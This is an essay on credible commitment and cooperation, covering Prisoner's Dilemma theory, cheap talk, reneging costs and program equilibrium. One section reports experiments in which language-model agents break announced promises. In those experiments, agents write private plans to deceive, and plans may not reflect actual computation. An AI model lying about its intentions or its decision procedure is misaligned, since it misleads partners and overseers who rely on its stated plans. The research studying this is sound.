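# Credible commitments to cooperate when agents may lie about how they decide

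## Commitment, cooperation and three ways to misrepresent a decision procedure

A credible commitment is one that others have reason to believe, because breaking it is impossible, detectable or unprofitable. Economists, philosophers and game theorists have studied such commitments since the 1950s, mainly because an agent that can make one can often get cooperation that it could not get by asking. Computer scientists took up the subject later, because one program can in principle learn how another will decide by reading its code, while people mostly have to take each other's word. In every version, the difficulty is that agents can deceive each other. An agent can misstate what it intends to do or how it decides, and even an agent that opens its decision rule to inspection may act on a different one.

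### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Most of the theory starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, which a small exchange can illustrate. Two traders, one with salt and one with grain, agree by letter to send each other a sack. A trader loses 1 by sending a sack and gains 3 by receiving one. Neither sack can arrive until both traders have decided whether to send. They will never trade again, and no court will enforce the agreement. Sending counts as cooperation and keeping as defection. In the table, the salt trader's payoff comes first.

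| | Grain trader sends | Grain trader keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Salt trader sends** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Salt trader keeps** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The four payoffs have conventional letters: the temptation T = 3 for keeping while the other sends, the reward R = 2 for a completed exchange, the punishment P = 0 when nobody sends, and the sucker's payoff S = −1 for sending and getting nothing back. Any symmetric two-player game with T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes a similar exchange, of a red cap for a blue one, alongside the better-known story of two prisoners each deciding whether to confess.

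If the grain is coming, the salt trader gets 3 by keeping the salt and 2 by sending it. If the grain is not coming, the trader gets 0 by keeping the salt and −1 by sending it. Keeping is better by 1 in both cases, because the trader loses 1 by giving up the sack, whatever arrives in return. In other Prisoner's Dilemmas the two differences can be unequal. Game theorists say that keeping strictly dominates sending, and the same holds for the grain trader.

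The standard prediction for such a game is a Nash equilibrium. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defined an equilibrium point as a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can get a higher payoff by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. The only equilibrium here is for both traders to keep. If both send, either could switch to keeping and get 3 instead of 2. In the outcomes where only one trader sends, that trader could switch to keeping and get 0 instead of −1.

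Randomising does not add another equilibrium. If the grain trader sends with probability *p*, the salt trader expects 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 from sending and 3*p* from keeping, so keeping is again better by 1 for every *p*. Nash made the general point that no equilibrium can involve a dominated strategy. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both traders would prefer the outcome in which each gets 2.

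People do not always play this way. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had two colleagues play a game of this structure a hundred times, and the players did not defect every time. Nash replied, in comments that Flood printed in his report, that this did not show defection to be irrational in a game played once. When a game is repeated, a player who defects risks losing the other's cooperation in later rounds. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, call repetition many game theorists' go-to explanation of cooperation. That explanation does not apply to a single exchange, so cooperation has to come from something the traders know about each other.

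Conitzer and Oesterheld also describe two charitable funds that each have a final $10,000 to give. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, but each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both give to the climate, each ends up with 40,000 units of value; if both clean streets, each gets 30,000. A fund that cleans streets while the other gives to the climate gets 50,000 and leaves the other with 20,000. Both funds would rather both give to the climate than both clean streets, but each does better by cleaning streets whatever the other does. Cooperation can also harm outsiders, as when two firms escape a Prisoner's Dilemma by keeping prices high at their customers' expense.

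The problem remains when the players move in turn. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. Each would gain from the other's help, but neither helps. Suppose the salt trader sends first and the grain trader decides after the salt has arrived. The grain trader then gets 3 by keeping the grain and 2 by sending it, so he keeps it. The salt trader can foresee this and sends nothing.

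### Commitment

The second mover has no way to give up the option to cheat. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) builds a theory of bargaining on a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". His example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house and wants the seller to believe that he will not go above $16,000. Saying so is unconvincing, but the buyer can make an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him, so his claim is now true and he no longer needs to deceive anyone.

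This works only if the buyer has really bound himself and the seller knows it. Schelling insists on both conditions and notes that the first can easily fail, because the seller may find the third party and pay a modest sum to have the bet called off. The second fails if the seller never hears of the bet or does not believe in it, in which case the buyer has given up his flexibility and gained nothing.

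In the house sale, commitment is a way to get a better price from an opponent. A promise is a commitment made to the other party for that party's benefit, and Schelling holds that an agreement requires one whenever it leaves any incentive to cheat. For example, though no corporation wants to be sued, the legal "right" to be sued lets it borrow, because nobody lends to a borrower against whom there is no remedy. In another of his examples, a kidnapper would gladly release a prisoner in exchange for silence, and the prisoner would gladly keep silent, but they may find no way to make the promise binding.

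One of the games in the essay is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the analysis also applies to the sacks. If the traders move in turn, only the one who moves second needs to be able to make a binding promise. Suppose the grain trader moves second and can bind himself to the rule "I send if you send". The salt trader then gets 2 by sending and 0 by keeping, so she sends, and the grain trader also gets 2 instead of 0. He gives up the chance of getting 3, but he never had that chance as long as she could foresee that he would keep his grain. If the traders move simultaneously, both need to be able to make binding promises.

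The grain trader's commitment has to be conditional. If he bound himself to send his sack *whatever happened*, the salt trader would have a reason to keep hers, and the payoffs would be 3 for her and −1 for him. Schelling discusses a similar game in which a conditional commitment has to be both a promise and a threat, because the committed player would otherwise prefer to do the opposite in both cases. In the sack game, the grain trader only has to bind himself to send grain if the salt comes, because he would keep the grain anyway if it didn't.

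Having such a rule among the grain trader's options is also not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a version where the second mover secretly picks one of four rules: always cooperate, always defect, copy the first move, or reverse it. The only equilibrium is still defection by the first player and "always defect" by the second. If the salt trader were going to send, "always defect" would earn the grain trader 3 and copying would earn him 2, so a trader who chooses his rule unobserved has no reason to choose copying. The conditional commitment therefore solves the game only when the other side believes it before moving.

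### Stated and inspected procedures

A decision procedure is the rule, program or disposition that determines what an agent does in each situation. The rule "I send if you send" is an example. Unlike a single action, a procedure also determines what the agent would have done in situations that never arose. A conditional cooperator is an agent whose procedure is to cooperate only with agents it believes are cooperating with it. The procedure need not be software. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) count a trained model's weights, a company's bylaws and a government's constitution as the same kind of commitment device, as long as others can see how they work.

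We describe agents by their procedures rather than their intentions because an agent may not act on an intention. The philosopher David Gauthier imagined "transparent" players, whose intentions are completely visible to others and who could in principle make their choices depend on each other's intentions. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why anyone should expect a player to carry out a visible intention if the player could gain by ignoring it. The salt trader may see correctly that the grain trader intends to send, but the grain trader may still change his mind once the salt is in his warehouse. A procedure, as we use the term here, is whatever actually produces the action. If the grain trader's procedure is to copy, he does not reconsider afterwards, because any reconsidering would be part of the procedure.

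When neither side moves first, conditional procedures may not determine a single outcome. If both traders follow "send if the other sends", they satisfy both rules by both sending their sacks or by both keeping them. If one trader's rule is to match the other's choice and the other's rule is to do the opposite, no outcome satisfies both rules. Programs that read each other's code have to deal with this problem. The central concept for such programs is program equilibrium, a pair of programs such that neither owner gains by submitting a different one.

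The simplest way for the other side to learn a procedure is to be told. A stated commitment is a message about what an agent will do or how it decides. Game theorists call such a message cheap talk when it binds nobody and sending it does not itself lower the sender's payoff. In an inspected commitment, the other side examines the procedure itself. Schelling mentions trucks that carry a sign saying that the driver has no control over the alarm and lock. The sign is a stated commitment. A thief who believes it has no reason to threaten the driver, but anyone can paint the same sign on a truck with an ordinary lock. To inspect the commitment, the thief would have to examine the lock.

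Inspection has an advantage because, as Schelling noted, it is easier to prove something true than something false. A firm can open audited books to support its claims about its costs only if those claims are true. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* accordingly suggests that the credibility of an agent's stated commitments probably depends on how interpretable the agent is to others. Others may be able to read an artificial agent's code in a way that they cannot read a human mind, but artificial agents lack the involuntary signs, such as visible anger, by which people reveal what they are about to do.

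Inspection also has to happen at the right time and place. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss disarmament, in which two sides give up options in alternating steps, and each needs to verify that the other has really taken its step before taking the next. Inspecting the other side's arsenal a month too early, or at the wrong depot, does little to verify that it has taken its step.

### Three lies

Suppose each trader has handed the decision to a program that controls the warehouse gate. The salt trader's program is an honest conditional cooperator. The grain trader wants to get her salt and keep his grain, and he could lie about three things.

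He could lie about what he will do. He writes "I will send the grain tonight" and leaves the gate shut. The message is about one action, not about how he decides. Such statements can be unreliable even when made in good faith. Schelling asks what to make of a buyer who declares himself firmly resolved not to go above a certain price, wins the concession, and perhaps never knew what he would have done had the seller refused. The salt trader gets −1 whether the man who promised the grain lied or changed his mind, so the difference matters little to her. She cares whether his action can differ from his message.

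He could also lie about what procedure he has. He writes "my program opens the gate whenever yours does", when his program never opens it. This claim is harder to refute because it covers cases that may not occur. If the salt trader keeps her sack, a conditional cooperator and a program that always defects will both keep the gate shut, so she can't tell which one he has. Unconditional cooperators also have a motive to pass for conditional ones, because anyone who recognises them can exploit them.

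The remaining lie is about which program makes the decision, and reading the disclosed program does not expose it. The grain trader sends a copy of a program, and the salt trader reads every line and correctly concludes that it is a conditional cooperator, as he said. But a different program operates the gate, so she still loses her salt. The Effective Altruism Foundation illustrates the problem with two robots that play a Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's source code, but unless someone verifies that the code's output moves the robot's finger, the code may indicate cooperation while the finger presses "defect". Duclaux and colleagues consider a closely related case, in which a player replaces a cooperative program with a defecting one that the opponent cannot tell apart from it. The owner can also make the swap after an honest inspection if he is still free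 to edit the program. In that case the disclosure was accurate, but the owner had not irreversibly given up his choice.

If the salt trader believes the lie, all three lies have the same effect on the payoffs. The liar gets 3 instead of the 2 he would have got from honest exchange, and she gets −1 instead of the 0 she would have got by being cautious. But the lies need different remedies. A penalty for breaking one's word can deter the first even if nobody can see how the other side decides. Reading the code exposes the second and makes the first largely irrelevant, since the reader no longer relies on the message. It doesn't help with the third, which misrepresents the connection between the code and the gate.

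When traders can lie, each chooses what to say, which procedure to install and what to show, as well as whether to send. A pair of honest conditional cooperators is then an equilibrium only if neither could earn more than 2 by switching to a dishonest combination of these choices. Which of these lies must be impossible, detectable or costly for cooperation to be an equilibrium?

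## Promises that nothing enforces

Suppose each trader sends the other one letter, both letters arrive before either trader decides about the sacks, and there is no penalty for breaking a promise. The letters are then cheap talk, and the grain trader can lie about what he will do without consequence.

### Cheap talk in the Prisoner's Dilemma

With letters added, a trader's strategy specifies what to write and whether to send the sack after each pair of letters that might cross. Suppose there were an equilibrium in which the grain trader sometimes sends his grain. Then he sends it with positive probability after some pair of letters that the traders sometimes exchange. If he wrote exactly as before but kept the grain after that pair, the salt trader would see the same letters and act the same way, and he would gain 1 each time he would otherwise have sent. He therefore had a better strategy,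 which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. The same argument applies to the salt trader, so both traders keep their sacks in every equilibrium of the game with letters.

The proof holds whatever the letters contain, including solemn oaths and detailed accounts of how a trader decides. It also holds for twenty rounds of correspondence, since a trader can write all twenty letters as before and then keep the grain. But it assumes that he can change his response to a letter. Evolving populations whose members have fixed responses can therefore behave differently for a while, if only cooperators happen to use a particular signal, called a "secret handshake".

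The grain trader wants her salt whether he sends his grain or keeps it, because the salt is worth 3 to him either way. He would therefore write the same letter whether he meant to cheat or to deal honestly, so she can't learn his intentions from it. Even if she believed his promise, she would do better by keeping her salt, because she would get 3 instead of 2. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, believing the other player's promise gives an ordinary self-interested player no reason to cooperate.

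### The stag hunt

That second obstacle is absent from the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can bring down a stag together but can each catch hares alone. The game theorist Robert Aumann used these payoffs in 1990:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Hunts hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Each hunter does best by hunting what the other hunts, so there are two equilibria in which neither randomises, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. Both hunters prefer the first, which gives each of them 9. But a hunter who thinks the other will hunt stag with probability *p* expects 9*p* from hunting stag and 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*) from hunting hare, so stag is worth the risk only if *p* is at least 7/8. Each hunter therefore needs a lot of reassurance, which talk might provide.

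The economist Joseph Farrell's work on cheap talk suggests asking whether the speaker would want to keep the promise if the listener believed it. Game theorists call a message that passes this test self-committing. "I will hunt stag" passes because, if the listener believes it and hunts stag, the speaker gets 9 by keeping the promise and 8 by breaking it. "I will send the grain" fails because the grain trader would get 2 by keeping the promise and 3 by breaking it.

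A stricter test is whether the speaker would want the listener to believe the message *only* if it were true. A message that passes is self-signalling, and Aumann objected that the stag hunter's promise is not. A hunter who has privately decided on hares gets 8 if the other hunter goes for the stag and 7 if the other also hunts hares, so he still wants the listener to believe that he will hunt stag. A hunter therefore has a reason to promise stag whatever he intends. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes Aumann as saying that an agreement on the better outcome "conveys no information about what the players will do".

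The objection depends on the payoff to a lone hare hunter. If it were 6 instead of 8, a hunter set on hares would prefer the other to hunt hares as well (7 instead of 6) and would have no reason to lie. The promise to hunt stag would then pass both tests. According to Charness, Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, suspected that talk would lead players to the better outcome even with Aumann's payoffs. The evidence in Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, partly supports each view. Without messages, their subjects drifted to the worse equilibrium, and messages moved play towards the better one. But agreements were fragile where, as in Aumann's game, each player strictly preferred the opponent to make one particular choice, whatever they chose themselves.

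### A cost for breaking one's word

To get cooperation in the sack game, breaking a promise has to cost something. Let a trader who promises to send and then keeps the sack lose *L*. The loss could be guilt, a damaged reputation or a deposit that the trader forfeits on defection. Keeping the sack is worth 1 more than sending it, whatever the other trader does, so a trader who has promised does best to send exactly when *L* ≥ 1. (At *L* = 1 the two choices are equally good.)

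This makes a promise believable, but it does not yet give either trader a reason to make one. Suppose both traders have *L* ≥ 1. If the grain trader promises unconditionally, the salt trader can stay silent and keep her salt, as she could against any unconditional commitment. Choosing whether to promise therefore has the same payoffs as choosing whether to send in the original game. Each trader gets 1 more by staying silent than by promising, whatever the other writes, so neither promises.

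The promise therefore has to depend on the other trader's promise. Suppose each writes "I will send if you promise the same". If both write it, both are bound to send, and each gets 2. A trader who stays silent leaves the other free to keep his sack, and gets 0. A trader who makes the promise and breaks it gets 3 − *L*, which is no more than 2 if *L* ≥ 1. In that case neither gains by deviating, and cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual silence is also an equilibrium, because a trader gains nothing by promising if the other stays silent. In other Prisoner's Dilemmas, *L* would have to be at least T − R, the gain from cheating a partner who cooperates.

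Each trader must also believe that the other's cost is high enough, but the salt trader cannot tell from the paper whether its writer has *L* = 1 or *L* = 0.

### How large a cost people would come to have

*Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs* (Heller and Sturrock, 2017) presents a model in which a dislike of breaking promises survives even though it costs its owner money whenever cheating would be profitable. In the model, the dislike survives only at a moderate strength.

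Their two players work on a joint project. Each first promises a level of effort *s* between 0 and 1, and the two promises are simultaneous and unconditional. Then each chooses an actual effort. A player who exerts effort *x* while the partner exerts *y* receives a material payoff of

*xy* − *cx*²/2,

where *c* > 1 sets the cost of effort. From this, Heller and Sturrock subtract a psychological cost of reneging,

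(*λ*/2)(*s* − *x*)²,

where *λ* is the player's aversion to breaking promises. Small breaches hurt a little and large ones hurt much more.

When *λ* = 0, the promises are cheap talk. The best reply to a partner's effort *y* is *y*/*c*, which is slightly less than *y*. Each player undercuts the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to do nothing. When *λ* is positive, the best reply is (*y* + *λs*)/(*c* + *λ*), a compromise between undercutting the partner and keeping the promise *s*. If two players with the same *λ* both promise 1, each delivers *λ*/(*λ* + *c* − 1). For *c* = 1.2 and *λ* = 1, each delivers about 0.83 and gets a material payoff of about 0.28, compared with 0.4 if both made full effort.

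A larger *λ* makes promises firmer, but this helps only up to a point. At *λ* = 10, each player delivers almost exactly what they promised, whatever the partner promised. A player can therefore promise a bit less than the partner without provoking much of a response, and with these numbers the best promise is about 87% of the partner's. Both players reason this way, so the promises fall to zero, just as the efforts did when promises had no force. The promises also fall to zero at *λ* = 0.1, because a promise with so little force barely raises the partner's effort. For *c* = 1.2, the formulas in the paper imply that both players promise the maximum only when *λ* is between about 0.18 and 2.42.

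The silent salt trader caused the same problem. A player who makes an unconditional promise and is very averse to reneging can't respond to a partner who offers less. In the sack game, the traders solve this by making the promise conditional. Heller and Sturrock's players can't make conditional promises, but a moderate aversion to reneging has a similar effect, because a player can still cut effort when the partner promises little. Their result is therefore not a reason to prefer a moderate *L* in the sack game, where a conditional promise works for any *L* of at least 1.

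To find which level of aversion would last, Heller and Sturrock imagine a large population whose members meet in random pairs, see each other's *λ* and play the equilibrium for that pair. The only stable uniform population is the one in which everyone has the highest *λ* at which both players still promise the maximum. With *c* = 1.2, that *λ* is about 2.42, and each player delivers about 0.92 and gets about 0.34. A newcomer with a slightly lower *λ* saves some effort, but the partner sees the lower *λ* and works less too, which leaves the newcomer slightly worse off. A newcomer with a higher *λ* sets off the undercutting of promises, and the pair achieves nothing.

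In both cases the partner has to notice the difference. Heller and Sturrock show that the result still holds if players observe a partner's aversion with a probability below 1, as long as that probability is high enough. If it is low but positive, they show only that players in any stable population have some aversion to reneging and exert some effort. If nobody could ever observe the aversion, it would presumably bring no benefit, since partners would treat players with and without it alike. So the model explains how promises can work without enforcement, but it relies on players being able to learn something about each other that the promise itself does not reveal.

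### Promises between people

People behave as if breaking a promise would make them worse off. In experiments by Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg (2006), one player decided whether to enter a partnership and the other could then work or shirk. Heller and Sturrock report that players made and kept promises to cooperate, although the only subgame-perfect equilibrium (one in which each player's choices are best at every point in the game) involved no cooperation. The players interacted only once, so concern for future dealings does not explain the result. Across several such experiments, subjects who could make promises broke some of them, but on average still did better than subjects who could not.

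People may keep promises that nothing enforces because they dislike breaking their word, or because they dislike disappointing someone who is counting on them. Christoph Vanberg (2008) separated the two motives by giving some players a new partner after messages had been exchanged. The new partner might be expecting cooperation because of a promise from somebody else. Players were more likely to honour promises they had made themselves than promises somebody else had made, which suggests that they dislike breaking their own word. The difference could matter for artificial agents, because an agent might have one of these motives and lack the other.

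Wider research on communication supports this. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) cites two meta-analyses (Balliet 2010; Jin, Spadaro and Balliet 2025) to support the view that communication is one of the strongest aids to cooperation between people in social dilemmas. It attributes much of the effect of group discussion to commitments that people make while talking and then keep. This is hard to reconcile with the proof above unless people bring their own *L* to the game.

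*L* is limited, though. In *Deception through telling the truth?!*, Sutter (2007) ran an experiment in which 285 senders each told a receiver which of two options would earn the receiver more. Only the senders knew the payoffs, and the option that was worse for the receiver was always better for the sender. When the sender could gain €1 by lying and the receiver would lose €1, 44% lied. When the receiver would lose €10 instead, 35% lied, which was not a statistically significant difference. When the gain and the loss were both €10, 59% lied. The senders were making statements about payoffs, not promises, but the results suggest that someone who keeps a promise when breaking it would earn them €1 may break it when they could earn €10.

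### Lies that work because other people are honest

If some people keep their word and others don't, a liar can be mistaken for an honest person. In 2003 the economist Vincent Crawford modelled this for lies about intentions. His example was the Allied invasion of France in 1944, when the Allies spent heavily on pretending they would land at Calais and then landed in Normandy. Such a feint should achieve nothing between fully rational opponents with opposed interests, because the defender knows the attacker would announce whichever target suited him and so ignores the announcement.

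Crawford added players with simpler habits. Some attackers always announce their true target, and some always announce the wrong one. Some defenders always believe what they hear, and some always assume the reverse. The other players are sophisticated, meaning they know roughly how common each habit is and choose the best reply. If believing defenders outnumber suspicious ones, a sophisticated attacker announces Calais and lands in Normandy. If enough attackers are truthful, even a sophisticated defender has reason to take the announcement seriously, so a lie can fool him too. According to Sutter, the central point is that sophisticated players can use deception to exploit boundedly rational ones.

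People can deceive by telling the truth, so a count of false statements can miss a good deal of deception. In each version of Sutter's experiment, between 25% and 32% of senders told the truth while expecting the receiver to do the opposite. Some of them may have thought that telling the truth was right. But when Sutter had teams play the sender and recorded their discussions, most of the teams that sent the true message meant to deceive. Counting these cases as deception raises its frequency by about 20 to 30 percentage points.

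Crawford's mechanism carries over to the sack game, except that the liar needs a partner who both believes him and feels bound to reciprocate. A salt trader who only believes him keeps her salt even when she expects the grain to come. Suppose that a fraction *r* of traders have *L* ≥ 1, the rest have *L* = 0, nobody can tell them apart, and everyone writes "I will send if you promise the same". An honest trader gets 2 from an honest partner and −1 from a liar, so she averages 3*r* − 1, compared with 0 if she stays silent. Honest traders are therefore willing to exchange promises only if at least a third of the traders are honest.

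A liar in the same population gets 3*r*, always 1 more than an honest trader. When half the traders are honest, honest traders average 0.5 and liars 1.5. Liars earn only from traders who keep their promises. If fewer than a third of traders are honest, the honest ones do better to stop promising, and then the liars get nothing either.

### Promises between language models

Several recent experiments have let language models talk before playing games like these. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative because the agents composed their own announcements. Groups of five agents played ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group, then chose an action in private. Announcements were not binding. The prompts told the agents to maximise their own outcome, so the results may partly reflect that instruction.

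Of the six games, the Diner's Dilemma is closest to the sack game. Five diners split a bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive meal. Each diner does best by ordering the expensive meal whatever the others order, but everyone gets 3 if all order cheap and only 2 if all order expensive. In groups of only GPT-5.2 agents, the agents acted against their announcements 96.7% of the time. They settled on ordering the expensive meal in every round and earned 2 each, so nearly all of their announcements must have been false promises to order cheap. But every agent had to announce something in each round, so the experiment does not show how often an agent would volunteer a promise.

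Claude Opus 4.6 also broke its word in every case in the opening round. In groups of only Claude agents, the rate of broken promises fell to 6% in the next round and then stayed between 12% and 28%. But agents can keep their word without cooperating. When Shi and colleagues put one Claude agent among four GPT agents, nearly all of them began by announcing the cheap meal and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round they announced the expensive meal and ordered it. The agents' ratings of their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to about 4 on a five-point scale, while everyone's payoff stayed at 2.

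The rate of broken announcements alone doesn't distinguish agents that cooperate after saying they won't from agents that do the reverse. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama-4-Maverick's agents broke their announcements 98.4% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5.2's. But they announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, and they earned 2.99 each.

In mixed groups Llama fared much worse. A single Llama agent tended to order the cheap meal when the others announced that they would, while the others ordered the expensive one regardless. Among four GPT agents it earned 0.82 a round to their 2.37, and among four Claude agents it earned 0.02 to their 2.62. When it spoke last, after hearing every announcement, its earnings fell to 0.23 with GPT and −0.10 with Claude. The gap did not close over ten rounds. Llama was close to the kind of player a liar needs in the sack game, one who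 believes the promise and cooperates because of it.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, tested nine models in single-round versions of the games. The models departed from their announced actions in 56.6% of scenarios. In games with two possible actions, they took more than 70% of the opportunities to gain by breaking from the announcement. But the researchers assigned the announcements, and a model may treat an assigned announcement differently from one it composed. The results therefore measure how readily models depart from a stated action, not how often they make false promises. In most cases the models' written reasoning did not acknowledge that they were breaking a promise.

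Other experiments find that talk raises cooperation. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, let pairs of small open-weight models exchange a one-sentence message before each of ten rounds. Depending on the game, the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated rose by about 26 to 30 percentage points. The games included a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the agents did not know how many rounds there would be, so repetition could have supported some cooperation. But without messages, two of the four models alternated between the two actions almost every round, even in a game where cooperating was best whatever the partner did. For those models, the messages may have worked more by steadying erratic play than by persuading. Lorè and colleagues measured how often agents switched actions but did not count broken promises.

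Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, measured how often agents' promises were deceptive. Five agents each had 20 tokens and could put any number into a pool, which grew by 60% and was then shared equally, so a contributor got back 0.32 of each token. When agents could send public and private messages, average cooperation rose from 59% to 92%, although the researchers counted any contribution above zero as cooperation. Qwen Plus was the exception, at 62%, and 20.3% of its messages containing a promise were deceptive by the researchers' measure. That figure was 33.5% when it could speak only in public. The researchers also report that Qwen broke 13.3% of its 143 explicit numerical promises, but they list this under a condition described as having no communication, so it is unclear what the figure represents.

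It is sometimes unclear whether a model understands its own promise. In one exchange in *From Apology to Action* (2026), a Claude agent proposed that both sides cooperate, then defected while its opponent cooperated. In another, a Claude agent described mutual defection as cooperation. The partner loses as much from a confused promise as from a dishonest one, but a penalty for lying would do little to prevent confusion.

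Another remedy might be to let agents read each other's private plans. In the Diner's Dilemma in *When Agents Lie*, more than 96% of the broken announcements by GPT-5.2 and Llama-4-Maverick followed a plan in which the agent had already written that it would announce one thing and do the other. The other agents never saw these plans. If they had, most of the false announcements would have fooled nobody. But a plan is also text the model generates, and Shi and colleagues caution that it may not reflect the computation that produces the action. An agent could also write a different plan if it expected others to read it.

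## Programs that read each other's source code

A program's source code, unlike a language model's written plan, determines what the program does, provided the computer runs the code that the other side has read. If the traders leave the decision about the sacks to two programs, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses, a trader can turn "I send if you send" into a rule that the other side can check line by line.

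### The program game

Each trader writes a program and submits it without seeing the other's. A computer gives each program the other's text as input, and each program ends by printing "send" or "keep". The printed words control the warehouse gates, and the traders get the payoffs of the sack game.

In a program equilibrium, neither trader gains by submitting a different program. Let A(B) denote what program A prints when it reads program B. If the salt trader submits A and the grain trader submits B, her action is A(B) and his is B(A). If he replaces B with B′, his action becomes B′(A) and hers becomes A(B′). In the original game, keeping was always better by 1 because the other trader's action stayed fixed. Here, a trader who switches to a program that keeps may cause the other program to keep too.

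According to Barasz, Christiano and colleagues in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that reads its opponent's source code, cooperates with itself and never cooperates with a defector. Ken Binmore also imagined players exchanging their code before a game, but he still considered cooperation irrational. In 2004, Tennenholtz defined and named the equilibrium concept in *Program Equilibrium*. He started from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

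A program that never finishes would leave the game without an outcome. Tennenholtz rules this out by using a programming language without loops, and he assigns a very low payoff to anyone who submits a malformed program. The rule "send if the other sends" can leave the outcome open, so it is not yet a program in this sense, and the programmer still has to specify how it finds out what the other will do. Researchers have found three main ways to do this.

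### Checking for an identical copy

The simplest cooperating program, which the later literature calls CliqueBot, prints "send" if the other program's text is identical to its own and "keep" otherwise. A standard programming technique lets a program refer to its own text. The circularity does not arise because the program never has to predict anything.

If both traders submit this program, the texts match, both programs send their sacks, and each trader gets 2. If the grain trader submits any other program, the texts don't match, so the salt trader's program keeps her salt. He then gets 0 if his program keeps his grain and −1 if it sends it. Deviating gets him at most 0 instead of 2, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

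Any difference in the text prevents cooperation. If the grain trader writes the same rule with an extra comment or in another programming language, both programs keep and both traders get 0. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer can add a list of other acceptable texts, but the list covers only programs the programmer already knew about.

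The traders therefore have to agree on an exact text in advance, and cheap talk is enough for that. If the grain trader proposes a text by letter and then submits a different one, the salt trader's program keeps, and the grain trader gets at most 0. He gains nothing by lying about which program he will submit, whereas he could gain 1 by lying about whether he would send.

### The commitment folk theorem

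Copy-checking programs can support many other agreements. In Tennenholtz's construction, each program plays its part in an agreed outcome if all the texts match. If one player's text differs, the others' programs hold that player to the lowest payoff they can impose. A player has no reason to deviate if the agreement gives them at least that payoff. This argument works for any number of players.

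In the sack game, the lowest payoff one trader can force on the other is 0, because a trader can always keep the sack. Any average payoffs the game can produce are therefore equilibrium payoffs, as long as neither trader gets less than 0. For example, the traders could agree that the grain trader always sends and the salt trader sends half the time. The salt trader would then average 2.5 and the grain trader 0.5.

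Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems. In 2010 Adam Tauman Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a commitment folk theorem for two-player games. They constructed a set of conditional commitments that lets players reach, in equilibrium, any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least the punishment level. The commitments are voluntary, so a player can always choose an action without committing.

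Their theorem also covers outcomes that need a joint lottery, while Tennenholtz's programs randomise independently. For example, two friends who prefer different restaurants but want to eat together could toss one coin to choose. If each tossed a separate coin, they would end up at different restaurants half the time. In the sack game, independent randomisation can produce every pair of average payoffs that a joint lottery could, because sending always lowers the sender's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 3.

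The theorems show that cooperation is possible, but not that it will happen. Two programs that always keep are also in equilibrium, and so are programs that carry out the lopsided agreement.

### Searching for a proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that could recognise a cooperator however its author had written it. Their FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that the other program cooperates with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Duclaux and colleagues analyse DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), a version with a limited search. DupocBot goes through all proofs of up to *k* symbols and prints "send" if one of them proves that the other program sends when it reads DupocBot. Otherwise it prints "keep".

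The proof-searcher sends when the other program always sends, because a short proof of this exists, and keeps when the other program always keeps, because there is no proof that it sends. Playing against a copy of itself is harder to analyze, because each copy sends only if it can prove that the other sends, which depends on what the other can prove. One might expect both searches to fail, so that both programs keep.

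Both programs send because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let C be the sentence "this program sends when it reads its copy". We can ignore the limit on proof length for now.

1. The code shows that if a proof of C exists, the program finds it and sends, which makes C true. The proof system can itself establish this, so it proves "if C is provable, then C".
2. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if C is provable, then C" also proves C.
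3. A proof of C therefore exists. Both copies find it, and both send.

The surprising step is Löb's theorem, which relies on a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then C". Suppose L is provable. The system can then prove that L is provable, and combining this with L gives a proof of C. By step 1, C is then true. This reasoning proves that if L is provable, then C, which is L itself. Since L is provable, C follows.

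The limited search needs a version of the theorem that tracks proof lengths, which Andrew Critch published in 2019. Duclaux and colleagues show that two copies of the limited program cooperate for every sufficiently large *k*, but do not compute how large *k* must be. The same kind of argument works for two proof-searchers with different source code. Barasz and colleagues show that such programs can cooperate even if they use different programming languages or, within limits, different proof systems.

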